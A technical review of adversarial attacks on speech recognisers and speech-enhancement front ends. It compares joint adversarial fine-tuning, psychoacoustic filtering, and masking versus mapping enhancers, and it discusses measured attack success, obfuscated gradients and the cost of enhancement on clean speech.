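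The trial also included a recogniser fine-tuned on attacks without an enhancer. The variant with the frozen recogniser gave the best results against both PGD-7 and PGD-500, so in this trial training an enhancer worked better than retraining the recogniser. Nafez and colleagues had found the opposite, but their enhancer, CleanUNet, had not been trained on attacks. The variant that updated both networks lowered the ground-truth WER under FGSM by 19.3 points on average. It is unclear why freezing the recogniser helps more against the stronger attacks. Two networks trained together may overfit to the attack used in training.

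When the limit rises to 0.1, even the frozen variant reaches a ground-truth WER of 82.84 per cent. No defence could be expected to do well at that limit, since the perturbation may be louder than the speech. The steep rise suggests that the attack was working properly.

The paper's abstract mistakenly reports that the frozen variant gave a mean "increase" of 22.3 points in ground-truth WER under PGD-7, which would mean that the defence made recognition worse. The tables show a decrease of that size. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition System using Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022), the version published at Interspeech, repeats the error in its abstract. The mean is also a poor guide to any one setting, because it combines perturbation limits at which the attack barely works with limits at which nothing helps. At ε = 0.01 the decrease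 was 53.3 points.

### Why training through the recogniser helps

Researchers had already found that an image denoiser can remove most of a perturbation without making the classifier more accurate. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a denoiser to minimise the pixel differences between its output and the clean image. On their larger stored attacks, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164. The classifier's accuracy was 14.4 per cent on the attacked images and 13.8 per cent after denoising, compared with 76.7 per cent on clean images.

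Liao and colleagues then found that the small residue grew from layer to layer of the classifier, and at the top it distorted the result almost as much as the full perturbation had. They call this the error amplification effect. To counter it, they replaced the pixel loss with the difference between the classifier's outputs for the denoised and clean images. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2 per cent, even though the new denoiser's images differed more from the clean ones, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images did. They think the denoiser partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a helpful one.

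The same reasoning applies to speech. If the enhancer leaves a small residue r, the recogniser's loss changes by about v · r, where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the enhanced audio. With v = (1, 0.5), as in the earlier two-sample recording, a residue of (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by about 0.15. A residue of (0.1, −0.2) leaves it almost unchanged, although this residue is larger and an L1 loss would penalise it more. Training the enhancer on the recogniser's loss teaches it which errors have little effect on recognition.

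But a better loss is not enough by itself. Liao and colleagues had trained and tested their denoiser on attacks generated without taking it into account. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to zero. Their targeted attacks succeeded every time. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 4 levels out of 255, a quarter of the largest change in the original tests.

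Denoisers needed to be trained on attacks that take them into account. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, retrained two image denoisers, one of them Liao and colleagues' design. They kept each denoiser's original loss and changed only the training attacks, computing them through the denoiser and classifier together. Both denoisers became clearly more robust to adaptive attacks, though not fully robust.

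Zhou and colleagues also show that an adaptive attack can make a denoiser amplify the perturbation. The attacked images were on average 7.51 from the clean images in L1 distance before denoising and 18.68 after it.

For small perturbations, the most an adaptive attacker can add to the loss is about

ε · ‖Jᵀv‖₁

where J is the enhancer's Jacobian. Training on stored attacks makes the enhancer's output accurate for those particular perturbations, but J can remain large in directions that none of them took. Joint fine-tuning looks for the worst direction at every update and trains the enhancer to shrink its effect.

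Zhou and colleagues also placed denoisers in front of classifiers that had already been through adversarial training, and these results show a limit to the gains. One such classifier was right on 43.29 per cent of images under adaptive PGD with no denoiser. Three earlier denoisers, trained on stored attacks, lowered this to 27.35, 13.71 and 7.86 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' own jointly trained denoiser gave 41.65 per cent, so joint training avoided most of this harm but gave no gain. The frozen recogniser in the speech trial had no adversarial training, so the enhancer had much more room to improve it. An enhancer might add little to a recogniser that is already robust.

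### What the speech trial leaves open

Joint fine-tuning replaced the stored attacks, which were computed without the enhancer, with recomputed ones. It also trained the enhancer on the recogniser's loss, whereas the earlier loss did not involve the recogniser. Training an enhancer on stored attacks with the recogniser's loss would have separated the effects of these changes. The image results suggest that both changes matter, but they do not show how much each contributes in speech.

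Every defended system in the trial used randomised smoothing, so there is no result for an enhancer without it. Smoothing alone did not protect the recogniser under PGD-500 at ε = 0.01, where the system with no enhancer had a ground-truth WER of 101.41 per cent. Its target WER was 16.37 per cent, so the attacker came closer to the chosen phrase than against the undefended recogniser. The noise added by smoothing could still have helped in combination with the enhancer, by making the attacker's gradients less reliable.

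Joshi and colleagues do not report that their attacker averaged gradients over the noise. The attack in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* averaged them over 16 passes and treated the enhancement step as the identity function in the backward pass. Taking 500 steps with fresh noise also has some averaging effect, because the useful part of the gradient accumulates while the random part tends to cancel. That may be why PGD-500 defeated smoothing so easily. But nobody has shown that this averaging is enough against the jointly tuned system, and a stronger attack could push the WER above 25.40 per cent.

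The trial shows that joint fine-tuning can make a masking network in a learned domain much more robust. It also did not include a mapping enhancer, so it is unclear how much a mapping network such as Demucs would gain.

It also has only one recogniser, and an enhancer trained through one recogniser might work less well with others. This problem was small for image classifiers. A denoiser that Liao and colleagues trained through one classifier raised the accuracy of a different one from 38.4 to 71.7 per cent on their larger white-box attacks, close to the 72.9 per cent reached with a denoiser trained for that second classifier. But these attacks did not take the denoiser into account. Zhou and colleagues combined a classifier-based loss with a pixel loss, and found that removing the pixel loss mainly hurt transfer to other classifiers. An enhancer meant for several recognisers might likewise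 need a loss on the waveform or spectrogram as well as the recogniser's loss.

### Making successful attacks audible

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, set a different goal. They assume that a determined attacker will always find a perturbation that works, and try to make sure that people can hear it. Their filter has no trained parameters. It uses the psychoacoustic model of an audio compression standard to compute a hearing threshold H for every time-frequency bin, and applies a binary mask:

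M(τ, k) = 0 if |Y(τ, k)| ≤ H(τ, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

Levels are in decibels, and Φ is a margin. When Φ is zero, the mask deletes sounds that people cannot hear, and higher values also delete faint sounds that they can. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The mask keeps or deletes each bin as a whole, so if loud speech hides a faint perturbation in the same bin, both remain.

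Eisenhofer and colleagues then retrained the recogniser, Kaldi, on about 81 hours of filtered readings from the Wall Street Journal. Retraining was necessary because psychoacoustic filtering raised the unmodified Kaldi's benign WER from 5.90 to 8.74 per cent, which suggests that Kaldi had been relying on sounds people cannot hear. After retraining, its WER was 6.10 per cent on filtered speech and 6.33 per cent without the psychoacoustic filter.

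Eisenhofer and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that computed gradients through both filters and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. They ran each attack for up to 2,000 iterations at each of four learning rates to make the recogniser transcribe a recording of about five seconds as "send secret financial report", and kept the least noisy success. They measured the perturbation's loudness with the segmental SNR, the average SNR of successive 16-millisecond pieces. A negative value generally means the perturbation is stronger than the speech.

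| System | Benign WER (%) | Successful attacks out of 50 | Mean segmental SNR of the successes (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, plain attack | 5.90 | 50 | 5.80 |
| Unmodified, attack with psychoacoustic hiding | 5.90 | 37 | 8.71 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10 | 50 | 3.36 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 6.13 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45 | 46 | −4.71 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68 | 27 | −7.14 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37 | 2 | −15.62 |
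| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 7.74 | 2 | −13.71 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83 | 0 | none succeeded |

The paper's headline figure is that the defence forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. This is the difference between 8.71 and −15.62 dB, but the second number is the mean of only two successful attacks. The result at Φ = 6 is more reliable because it comes from 46 successful attacks. Their perturbations were about 13 dB stronger relative to the speech than those of the hidden attacks on the unmodified recogniser. The benign WER rose by about half a point.

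At high Φ, 48 of 50 attacks failed. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that an attacker with no limit on loudness could simply replace the recording with the spoken command, so the search must have missed solutions that exist. One likely reason is that the attack multiplies the gradient by the mask M on the backward pass, so a deleted bin gets a gradient of zero, even though making it louder would bring it back above the threshold. Success also depended on the learning rate, ranging from 10 to 43 of 50 attempts at Φ = 6. If the attack used a smooth approximation of the threshold, it might succeed more often and with quieter perturbations.

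Eisenhofer and colleagues checked the loudness figures with listeners, which few studies of defences do. They recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. Participants compared the original recording, an attack on the unmodified recogniser, attacks on three settings of Dompteur and a deliberately degraded version. Participants could clearly tell the attacks on Dompteur from the original recordings. Differences between the versions explained about three quarters of the variation in ratings, though the original and deliberately degraded versions account for part of that.

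Attacks are easier to hide in music. At Φ = 0, all 50 attacks hidden in music succeeded with a mean segmental SNR of 26.35 dB, compared with 23.26 dB for the plain attack on the unmodified recogniser, so the filter had not forced the perturbations to become louder. Forty-five still succeeded at Φ = 6, with a mean of 16.03 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that segmental SNR is higher for music because its loudness varies more, and say that the results sound about as distorted as the speech examples.

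Dompteur and joint fine-tuning are hard to compare directly because Joshi and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation and measured the damage to the transcript, while Eisenhofer and colleagues required the recogniser to output the attacker's exact transcript and measured how loud the perturbation had to be. In practice, Dompteur requires a new recogniser but its filter takes hardly any computation, whereas the frozen variant of joint fine-tuning leaves the recogniser unchanged but runs a second neural network on every recording.

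### Perturbations outside the training family

Joint fine-tuning prepares an enhancer for perturbations like those it was trained on. In the speech trial, these were noise added to the waveform within an L∞ limit. The speaker recogniser that Chen and colleagues trained against PGD had no resistance to Kenansville, which deletes sound, and an enhancer could have a similar weakness. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that altering learned features of the speech, instead of adding noise to the waveform, gave four adversarially trained versions of Whisper WERs of 67 to 71 per cent on LibriSpeech, compared with 30 to 39 per cent under the strongest waveform attack. Those defences were retrained recognisers, and a jointly tuned enhancer has not yet been tested against the same attack.

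## Is a masking model harder to attack than a mapping model?

A masking model seems slightly harder to attack, though there is little evidence. When researchers built a mapping model and a masking model from the same network and attacked both, they had a little less control over the masking model, using perturbations of about the same loudness. Those attacks were meant to change what a listener hears. An attacker who only wants to mislead a recogniser needs much smaller changes, and nobody has shown that either kind of enhancer resists these smaller changes better than the other.

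### One network, two kinds of output

Makarov and colleagues presented the comparison in May 2026 at ICASSP, a conference on signal processing. The main difference between their two enhancers is that one outputs the clean spectrogram and the other outputs a complex ratio mask. Both use a U-Net called NCSN++ and were trained on the same 86 hours of speech to minimise the squared error of the complex spectrogram. The noise in the training mixtures ranged from 17.5 dB weaker than the speech to 2.5 dB stronger. Demucs and DeepFilterNet3, which Zhang and colleagues placed in front of recognisers, differ from each other in much more than their output.

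The attacker starts with a noisy recording of one sentence and a clean recording of another, and looks for a perturbation that makes the enhancer output the second sentence when given the first. The attack is white-box and takes 150 gradient steps through the enhancer, without involving a recogniser. Five versions of Whisper then transcribe the output, and their average target WER measures how closely the transcripts match the attacker's sentence.

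Three other scores measure the sound itself. DistillMOS predicts how listeners would rate the output, POLQA (the successor to PESQ) compares it with the attacker's recording, and ESTOI is a variant of the intelligibility score STOI. High values on these three, or a low target WER, mean that the attack succeeded.

Here ε limits the perturbation's total size, ‖δ‖₂, instead of the change in any one sample, and λ is the number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed the hearing threshold. The table gives the results for λ = 20 and ε = 10, where the perturbation was on average 12.9 dB below the recording for both models.

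| Measure of attack success | Mapping | Mask | Gap | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistillMOS | 2.54 ± 0.51 | 2.19 ± 0.41 | 0.35 | ±0.13 |
| POLQA | 1.81 ± 0.43 | 1.57 ± 0.32 | 0.24 | ±0.11 |
| ESTOI | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.04 | ±0.03 |
| Target WER (%) | 20 ± 102 | 23 ± 90 | 3 | ±27 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that the ± figures are standard deviations over the 100 pairs of recordings and that the two columns are independent. If both models were tested on the same pairs, comparing them pair by pair would give narrower margins.

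The attacker's sentence sounded clearly better from the mapping model than from the masking model, according to DistillMOS and POLQA. ESTOI also favours the mapping model, but only barely. The three-point gap in target WER is well within the 27-point margin, so it is not evidence of a difference.

A few extreme results make that margin so wide. If 99 pairs had a target WER of 10 per cent and one had 1,000 per cent, the mean would be 20 per cent and the standard deviation 99, almost exactly the figures for the mapping model. Whisper can produce such an extreme result when the audio is unclear and it outputs a long run of words that weren't spoken.

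With a looser hearing limit, λ = 40, the gaps were again clear, at 0.35 in DistillMOS and 0.30 in POLQA. With λ = 0, the attack failed against both models. The target WER was 137 per cent for the mapping model and 134 per cent for the masking model, and POLQA was 1.07 for both. So the masking model has an advantage only where the attack works.

Even the clear gaps call for some caution. The margins of error account for the choice of recordings but not for randomness in training, and retraining the same network from a different random start might shift the scores by a similar amount. Also, a masking model that generally produced slightly rougher sound would score lower on DistillMOS and POLQA even if the attacker controlled it just as well. Makarov and colleagues call the mask only "somewhat less vulnerable".

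For the mapping model, they also varied the size of the perturbation while keeping λ at 20.

| ε | Perturbation below the recording (dB) | Target WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 20 |
| 6 | 21.2 | 45 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 117 |

Carlini and Wagner got DeepSpeech to transcribe audio as their chosen phrase every time, with perturbations about 31 dB below the audio. They measured loudness by peak amplitude, so their figure is not strictly comparable with those for enhancers, but changing the sentence in an enhancer's output evidently takes a much louder perturbation than changing the sentence in a recogniser's transcript.

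### A diffusion model under the same attack

Makarov and colleagues trained a third enhancer, a diffusion model, on the same network. It starts from the noisy spectrogram with random noise added and removes the noise in 25 small steps, each of which uses fresh random numbers. With λ = 20 and ε = 10, the attack was less successful on the diffusion model than on the mapping, with a target WER of 80 per cent compared with 20. This gap is well above the margin of about 22 points, and the perturbation was also 5 dB louder for the diffusion model.

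To find out where the resistance comes from, they removed all limits on the perturbation and changed one setting of the diffusion model at a time. σmax is the highest level of random noise the model uses, normally 0.5.

| Model, attacked without limits | POLQA | Target WER (%) | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 4.09 | 2 | −2.9 |
| Diffusion, 25 steps, fresh noise | 2.28 | 47 | −11.0 |
| Diffusion, same noise every time | 3.03 | 27 | −7.7 |
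| Diffusion, 15 steps | 2.99 | 22 | −6.6 |
| Diffusion, 35 steps | 1.92 | 57 | −13.5 |
| Diffusion, σmax = 0.3 | 1.61 | 69 | −15.3 |
| Diffusion, σmax = 0.7 | 2.77 | 28 | −11.5 |

Keeping the random numbers fixed made the attack more successful, so some of the protection comes from randomness. The POLQA scores are better evidence for this than the WER, because a 20-point difference in WER is within the likely margin of error for 100 pairs. But randomness can't be the whole explanation, because the model with fixed noise was still far harder to steer than the mapping model, and cutting the number of steps from 25 to 15 helped the attacker about as much as fixing the noise did.

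Some of the diffusion model's resistance probably reflects a weak attack. An attacker with no limits can subtract the user's recording and add a clean recording of the target sentence, which any working enhancer would then output. If the two recordings were unrelated and had equal energy, this perturbation would have an SNR of −3 dB. The unlimited attack on the mapping model ended at −2.9 dB with almost no errors. Against the diffusion model, the same search ended at −11 dB and still got about half the words wrong, so it failed to find a solution that must exist.

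Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients, one of which is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The diffusion model's long chain of steps and its fresh noise could both obfuscate the gradient. Averaging the gradient over several runs at each step of the attack would show how much resistance is left.

### A ceiling on the gain

One possible reason a mask would give the attacker less control is that its gains have an upper limit. This is an inference from the design, and no experiment has tested it separately.

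The complex mask of Makarov and colleagues has a maximum gain of about 2.83, or 9 dB. With Y for the attacked recording, every bin of the output obeys

|Ŝ| ≤ 2.83 · |Y|

so an attacker who wants a sound of magnitude A in some bin of the output has to bring the input there up to at least A/2.83. Suppose the attacker's sentence needs a magnitude of 4 in a bin where the user's recording has only 0.2. The input must reach 1.41, so the perturbation must be at least 1.21, six times as strong as the recording in that bin. A mapping network has no such ceiling. It could in principle output 4 in a bin that the attacker had not touched, in response to changes at other times and frequencies.

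The small measured gap fits this explanation. The test recordings contained a lot of background noise, so few bins were nearly empty and the ceiling would seldom have limited the attacker. The mask's advantage should be larger on recordings with silent backgrounds.

An older comparison from music also suggests that masking is harder to attack. In *Adversarial attacks on audio source separation*, Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020) attacked two networks that extract the vocals from a song: the original Demucs, which maps waveforms to waveforms, and Open-Unmix, which applies masks to a spectrogram. They searched for a perturbation that changed the extracted vocals as much as possible. A perturbation about 37 dB below the music lowered the signal-to-distortion ratio of the vocals by 5.83 dB for Demucs and 2.66 dB for Open-Unmix.

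Demucs did worse, but it also differs from Open-Unmix in its layers and in working on samples instead of a spectrogram, so the effect of outputting a signal instead of a mask can't be separated from the effect of the rest of the design. It seems not to matter much which representation the attacker used to compute the perturbation, since Open-Unmix lost 2.50 dB when the attack worked directly on the waveform.

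Takahashi and colleagues also found that the attacks either suppressed the vocals or let in more of the other instruments. The attacks never made a network produce unrelated noise, although that would have been an easy way to change the output. A masking model could hardly produce such noise, but Demucs, a mapping model, did not produce it either. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that mapping networks learn a masking strategy internally. If so, a mapping network rarely uses its freedom to create sound that the input lacks, and a ceiling on the gain restricts the attacker less than the formula suggests.

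### Four public denoisers

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four publicly downloadable enhancers: Demucs, FRCRN, MP-SENet and Full-SubNet+. Their main attack was untargeted and aimed to make the enhanced speech unintelligible while the input still sounded normal.

Of the four models, Demucs is the only pure mapping. Schwarzer and colleagues describe the other three as complex ratio masks, and Chen and colleagues also classify FRCRN this way. MP-SENet may be partly a mapping, however, because its developers describe it as estimating magnitude and phase explicitly and in parallel.

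The attack used projected gradient descent to lower the STOI of the output. After each step, it clipped the perturbation in every time-frequency bin to 12 dB below the computed hearing threshold. The thresholds also accounted for how a loud sound hides quieter ones just before and after it. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each attack for about an hour on one graphics processor, which allowed 20,000 steps against Demucs and Full-SubNet+, 10,000 against MP-SENet and 5,000 against FRCRN. They then repeated the attack with 5,000 steps for every model, on speech with room echo and background noise at 30 dB.

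The table shows the change in STOI from the enhancer's input to its output. Without an attack, all four models raised STOI by 0.03 to 0.06. Some changes exceed 1 because STOI is based on correlations and can fall below zero.

| Model | Output form | Parameters (millions) | Change in STOI, equal time | Change in STOI, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | mapping | 33.5 | −1.08 | −1.08 ± 0.18 |
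| FRCRN | mask | 10.3 | −0.99 | −1.03 ± 0.16 |
| MP-SENet | mask, perhaps with mapped phase | 2.3 | −1.25 | −1.26 ± 0.10 |
| Full-SubNet+ | mask | 8.7 | −0.49 | −0.34 ± 0.25 |

With 20 recordings per model, the margin of error for the difference between Demucs and FRCRN is about 0.11, so the observed difference of 0.05 could be due to chance. MP-SENet did worse than Demucs by more than the margin, though its clips lasted five seconds instead of ten. Demucs, the mapping model, therefore did about as well as one masking model (FRCRN), better than another (MP-SENet) and much worse than Full-SubNet+. Model size does not explain the order either, since the largest and smallest models both failed completely.

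The perturbations were also specific to each model. One computed for Demucs left the other three working normally, and one computed for FRCRN had no effect on the other masks. If all masks shared a weakness, a perturbation computed for one should have at least some effect on the others.

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then listened to the results for Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet, with the perturbations kept 16 dB below the hearing threshold. They could transcribe hardly anything from the attacked outputs. Their word accuracy was at least 46 percentage points lower, at 95 per cent confidence, than for either the attacked inputs or the outputs from unattacked speech. When asked to tell attacked inputs from the originals, they were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This difference was not significant on the conservative test that Schwarzer and colleagues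 used, though they note that it might be on other tests.

The listening test confirms that the attack works on people, but it can't rank the three enhancers because the participants heard only six attacked outputs, two from each model.

Targeted attacks were less successful under these strict limits. The outputs were closer to the attacker's sentence than to the original by STOI, but a listener could make out at most a faint robotic trace of it. Makarov and colleagues did make their enhancers output a different sentence, but with perturbations that people would hear. So far, an attacker who must stay inaudible can destroy the original speech but can't make the enhancer produce a different intelligible sentence.

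### Why Full-SubNet+ looked stronger

Schwarzer and colleagues traced the better result for Full-SubNet+ to exploding gradients. During the attack, the gradient of the STOI with respect to the waveform often reached a length of 10³⁰ or more. The attack limits each gradient's length to 10 before using it, but the calculation still became unstable.

The number format could be part of the cause. Ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 samples, so a gradient of that magnitude has a typical entry above 10²⁷. Computing the magnitude requires squaring the entries, but the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The result becomes infinity, and dividing the gradient by it loses the direction the attacker needed.

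Even a correctly computed gradient of that size would be of little use. The STOI can only change by about 2, so a slope of 10³⁰ can only hold over a tiny distance. Any step large enough to matter would go beyond that distance, where the gradient no longer predicts how the STOI changes.

The result shows only that one search method had trouble finding perturbations against Full-SubNet+, not that the model is safe. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that attacks without gradients might do better, but they did not try any on it. The result is also not evidence that masking models are harder to attack, since FRCRN outputs a complex mask too and failed about as badly as Demucs.

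### A recogniser needs less persuading

An attacker has to change most of an enhancer's output to make it produce a new sentence, but can make a recogniser transcribe the wrong words with a suitable small error that leaves the enhanced speech sounding right. A ceiling on the gain does little to prevent such errors.

For clean speech S and a perturbation δ, the attack changes a masking model's output in each bin by

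M(S + δ) · δ + [M(S + δ) − M(S)] · S

The left-hand part is the perturbation that passes through the mask, and the ceiling limits it to 2.83 times |δ|. But the perturbation hardly needs amplifying. In bins full of speech the mask's gain is close to 1, so the perturbation keeps roughly its original strength, which was already enough to mislead an undefended recogniser.

The right-hand part arises because the attack also changes the gains, which multiply the speech itself. This error can be much larger than δ in the same bin, because the network computes each gain from the whole spectrogram. Suppose a bin holds speech of 4 and a perturbation of 0.04, which is 40 dB weaker, and the attack raises the gain there from 1 to 1.045, far below the ceiling of 2.83. The output is then 4.22, an error of 0.22. That is more than five times the perturbation and 25 dB below the speech, slightly stronger than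 the perturbations Nafez and colleagues used to make nearly every transcribed word wrong.

The effect on a recogniser depends on how strongly the enhancement model's output reacts to small changes in the input, which depends on the training. A mapping network has no built-in advantage, because its form doesn't stop it from reacting as strongly as a masking network.

Schwarzer and colleagues came across this weakness in a study of human hearing. Before they settled on STOI, they tried attacks that directly raised Whisper's word error rate on the enhanced speech, or lowered the score of a network that predicts sound quality. These attacks worked poorly for the study because they only made the enhancer output adversarial noise against the scoring network. But an operator who relies on the enhancer to protect Whisper has to worry about exactly this kind of attack. Schwarzer and colleagues give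 no figures for these trials, and they average their published Whisper scores over all four enhancers, so the scores can't be used to compare masks with Demucs.

Training has made a far larger difference to recognition than any measured between masking and mapping. In the trial by Joshi and colleagues, joint fine-tuning of a masking enhancer cut the ground-truth WER under adaptive attack from 94 to 25 per cent.

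### The trial nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained a mapping model and a masking model on the same adversarial data, attacked each together with a recogniser, and compared the transcripts. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison.

| Study | Mapping and mask compared | Enhancer trained on attacks | Attack computed through the enhancer | Target of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
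| Makarov and colleagues | yes, same network | no | yes | the enhanced speech |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | yes, different networks | no | yes | the enhanced speech |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes, different networks | no | no | speech recognisers |
| Chen and colleagues | no matched pair | yes | no | a speaker recogniser |
| Joshi and colleagues | mask only | yes | yes | a speech recogniser |

The missing trial could start from the design of Makarov and colleagues, which has one network and two output layers. The masking and mapping versions would both undergo joint adversarial fine-tuning with the recogniser frozen, and PGD with several hundred steps would then attack each complete system. A third version, a mapping whose output in each bin is capped at 2.83 times the input, could test the argument about the ceiling. If it resisted attacks as well as the mask did, the ceiling would be the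 likely reason. If it did no better than the plain mapping, something other than the ceiling would explain any advantage the mask had.

Such a trial would need more than the usual 100 utterances. Judging by the margins in the 2026 codec study, 500 utterances would be barely enough to separate two enhancers whose WERs are near 25 per cent and 3 points apart. Each version would also have to be trained several times from different random starts, because a gap that small could otherwise be due to chance in a single training run.

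## What does enhancement cost when the speech is clean?

An enhancer placed in front of a recogniser processes every recording, and almost all of them are ordinary, unattacked speech, on which it usually adds errors. The fine-tuned Demucs of Sreeram and colleagues added about a tenth of a percentage point to the WER, while a widely used public denoiser added up to three points on recent recognisers. Whether the defence is worth these extra errors depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm a successful one can do.

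### Cleaner to the ear, worse for the recogniser

Enhancement can delete speech along with the noise, especially weak consonants and faint high frequencies. It can also add artefacts, sounds that were in neither the speech nor the noise. For example, a binary mask that switches neighbouring bins on and off leaves short isolated tones called musical noise. Even otherwise harmless changes can cause errors if the recogniser's training data contained nothing like them.

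Enhancement can raise speech quality scores and still make recognition slightly worse. Sawata, Kashiwagi and Takahashi (2021), in *Improving Character Error Rate Is Not Equal to Having Clean Speech*, trained a masking network in the usual way, to bring its output close to the clean spectrogram. On noisy English speech, the network raised PESQ from 2.77 to 3.02 and improved all five other quality scores, but the recogniser's character error rate rose from 11.0 to 11.1 per cent.

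Sawata and colleagues then trained the same network to reduce recognition errors. The recogniser returned only transcripts, so they trained a second network to predict its error rate from the audio and used that network's gradient to train the first. The character error rate fell to 10.0 per cent, although the output kept much more of the noise. The test had only 286 recordings, so a gain of one point is not strong evidence. The method could interest operators whose recogniser is an online service, because joint adversarial fine-tuning needs gradients they cannot get. But the method was not tested against attacks, and a network that predicts average error rates may poorly predict the errors caused by perturbations computed from the recogniser's own gradient.

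### Splitting the error into noise and artefacts

To find out which errors do the damage, Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, split the enhancer's output ŝ into three parts:

ŝ = s_target + e_noise + e_artif

They look for the combination of the true speech s and the true noise n, including slightly delayed copies of both, that comes closest to ŝ. The part of ŝ that the speech alone can explain is s_target. The further part that the noise explains is e_noise, and whatever remains is the artefact. With P_s for projection onto the speech and P_s,n for projection onto speech and noise together, the parts are

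s_target = P_s ŝ

e_noise = P_s,n ŝ − P_s ŝ

e_artif = ŝ − P_s,n ŝ

Suppose a recording has three samples, the speech is (1, 0, 0) and the noise is (0, 1, 0). If the enhancer outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), then s_target is (0.9, 0, 0), the residual noise is (0, 0.1, 0) and the artefact is (0, 0, 0.2), which no combination of speech and noise could produce.

Iwamoto and colleagues ran a Conv-TasNet enhancer on 5,000 recordings in which the noise was as strong as the speech. They separated the enhancer's errors into artefacts and residual noise, scaled each up or down, recombined the parts and gave the result to a recogniser trained on noisy speech. Reducing the artefacts lowered the WER greatly, while reducing the residual noise had much less effect. The researchers think this is because residual noise resembles the recogniser's training data, whereas artefacts are varied and rarely occur in it.

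On clean speech n is zero, so every error the enhancer makes is an artefact, apart from simple changes such as a different loudness. If an attacker has added a perturbation δ, n is that perturbation, and any of it that remains after enhancement is more harmful than leftover street noise.

### Mixing some of the input back in

A simple remedy is to add some of the unprocessed input to the enhancer's output. With y for the input and w for its share, the mixture is

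(1 − w) · ŝ + w · y

The artefacts shrink by the factor 1 − w, because y contains only speech and noise. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, prove that the ratio of speech and noise to artefacts improves whenever ŝ and y are positively correlated, which is true of almost any working enhancer. They also tried a training loss that gives artefacts extra weight:

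−10 · log₁₀( ‖s_target‖² / ‖e_noise + α · e_artif‖² ), with α above 1

The table gives their results with a recogniser trained on noisy speech. On the simulated recordings, its WER was 4.4 per cent for the speech without noise.

| Audio given to the recogniser | WER, simulated noise (%) | WER, real recordings (%) | PESQ, simulated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 15.9 | 28.7 | 1.21 |
| Enhanced | 16.6 | 31.7 | 2.00 |
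| Enhanced, 40 per cent input mixed in | 13.0 | 22.5 | 1.53 |
| Enhanced, artefact-weighted loss | 13.0 | 22.3 | 1.94 |

Mixing lowered both the PESQ score and the WER. The exact share matters little, since Iwamoto and colleagues found a relative improvement of about 20 per cent on real recordings for shares between roughly 23 and 44 per cent.

For a defence, however, mixing returns part of the attack. If the input is x + δ and the enhancer is perfect, the mixture is

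(1 − w) · x + w · (x + δ) = x + w · δ

so a share w of the input brings back a share w of the perturbation. If the enhancer instead makes an error e on clean speech, mixing reduces that error to (1 − w) · e. A share of 40 per cent therefore lowers the enhancer's own error by 4.4 dB and restores the perturbation at 8 dB below its original level. That may still be enough to mislead the recogniser. In one of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a perturbation at half its original size, 6 dB down, still produced a WER of 59 per cent.

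An attacker who knows w can also amplify δ by a factor of 1/w, which is 8 dB when w is 40 per cent. The recogniser then receives the original perturbation at full strength, even if the enhancer removes all of the perturbation from its own output. Mixing therefore limits the protection that any enhancer can provide.

Artefact-weighted training has a similar drawback, since the network produces fewer artefacts by leaving more noise. The ratio of speech to residual noise fell from 17.7 to 13.1 dB. When Ochiai and colleagues added the artefact ratio itself to the loss, the network scored very well on some recordings by returning the noisy input almost unchanged. On attacked speech, that output would still contain the adversarial perturbation.

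### Does a mask damage clean speech less than a mapping?

A masking network can easily leave audio unchanged, so one would expect it to do less harm than a mapping network. Du, Zhang and Han (2018), in *Investigation of Monaural Front-End Processing for Robust ASR without Retraining or Joint-Training*, compared masking and mapping using the same recurrent network. In one version, the network enhanced the log-mel features and passed them straight to the recogniser. In another, they used it to enhance the log STFT magnitudes, then rebuilt a waveform using the phase of the noisy input. The recogniser was a neural network trained on both clean and noisy speech. The table gives its WERs in per cent on the test recordings.

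| Recording | No enhancement | Mapping, features | Masking, features | Mapping, waveform | Masking, waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet booth | 4.03 | 4.58 | 3.92 | 4.76 | 4.30 |
| Microphone close to the mouth | 8.11 | 8.36 | 7.12 | 10.07 | 8.93 |
| Simulated noise | 15.14 | 15.10 | 13.44 | 19.35 | 17.08 |
| Real noise | 25.44 | 26.34 | 22.36 | 25.90 | 24.70 |

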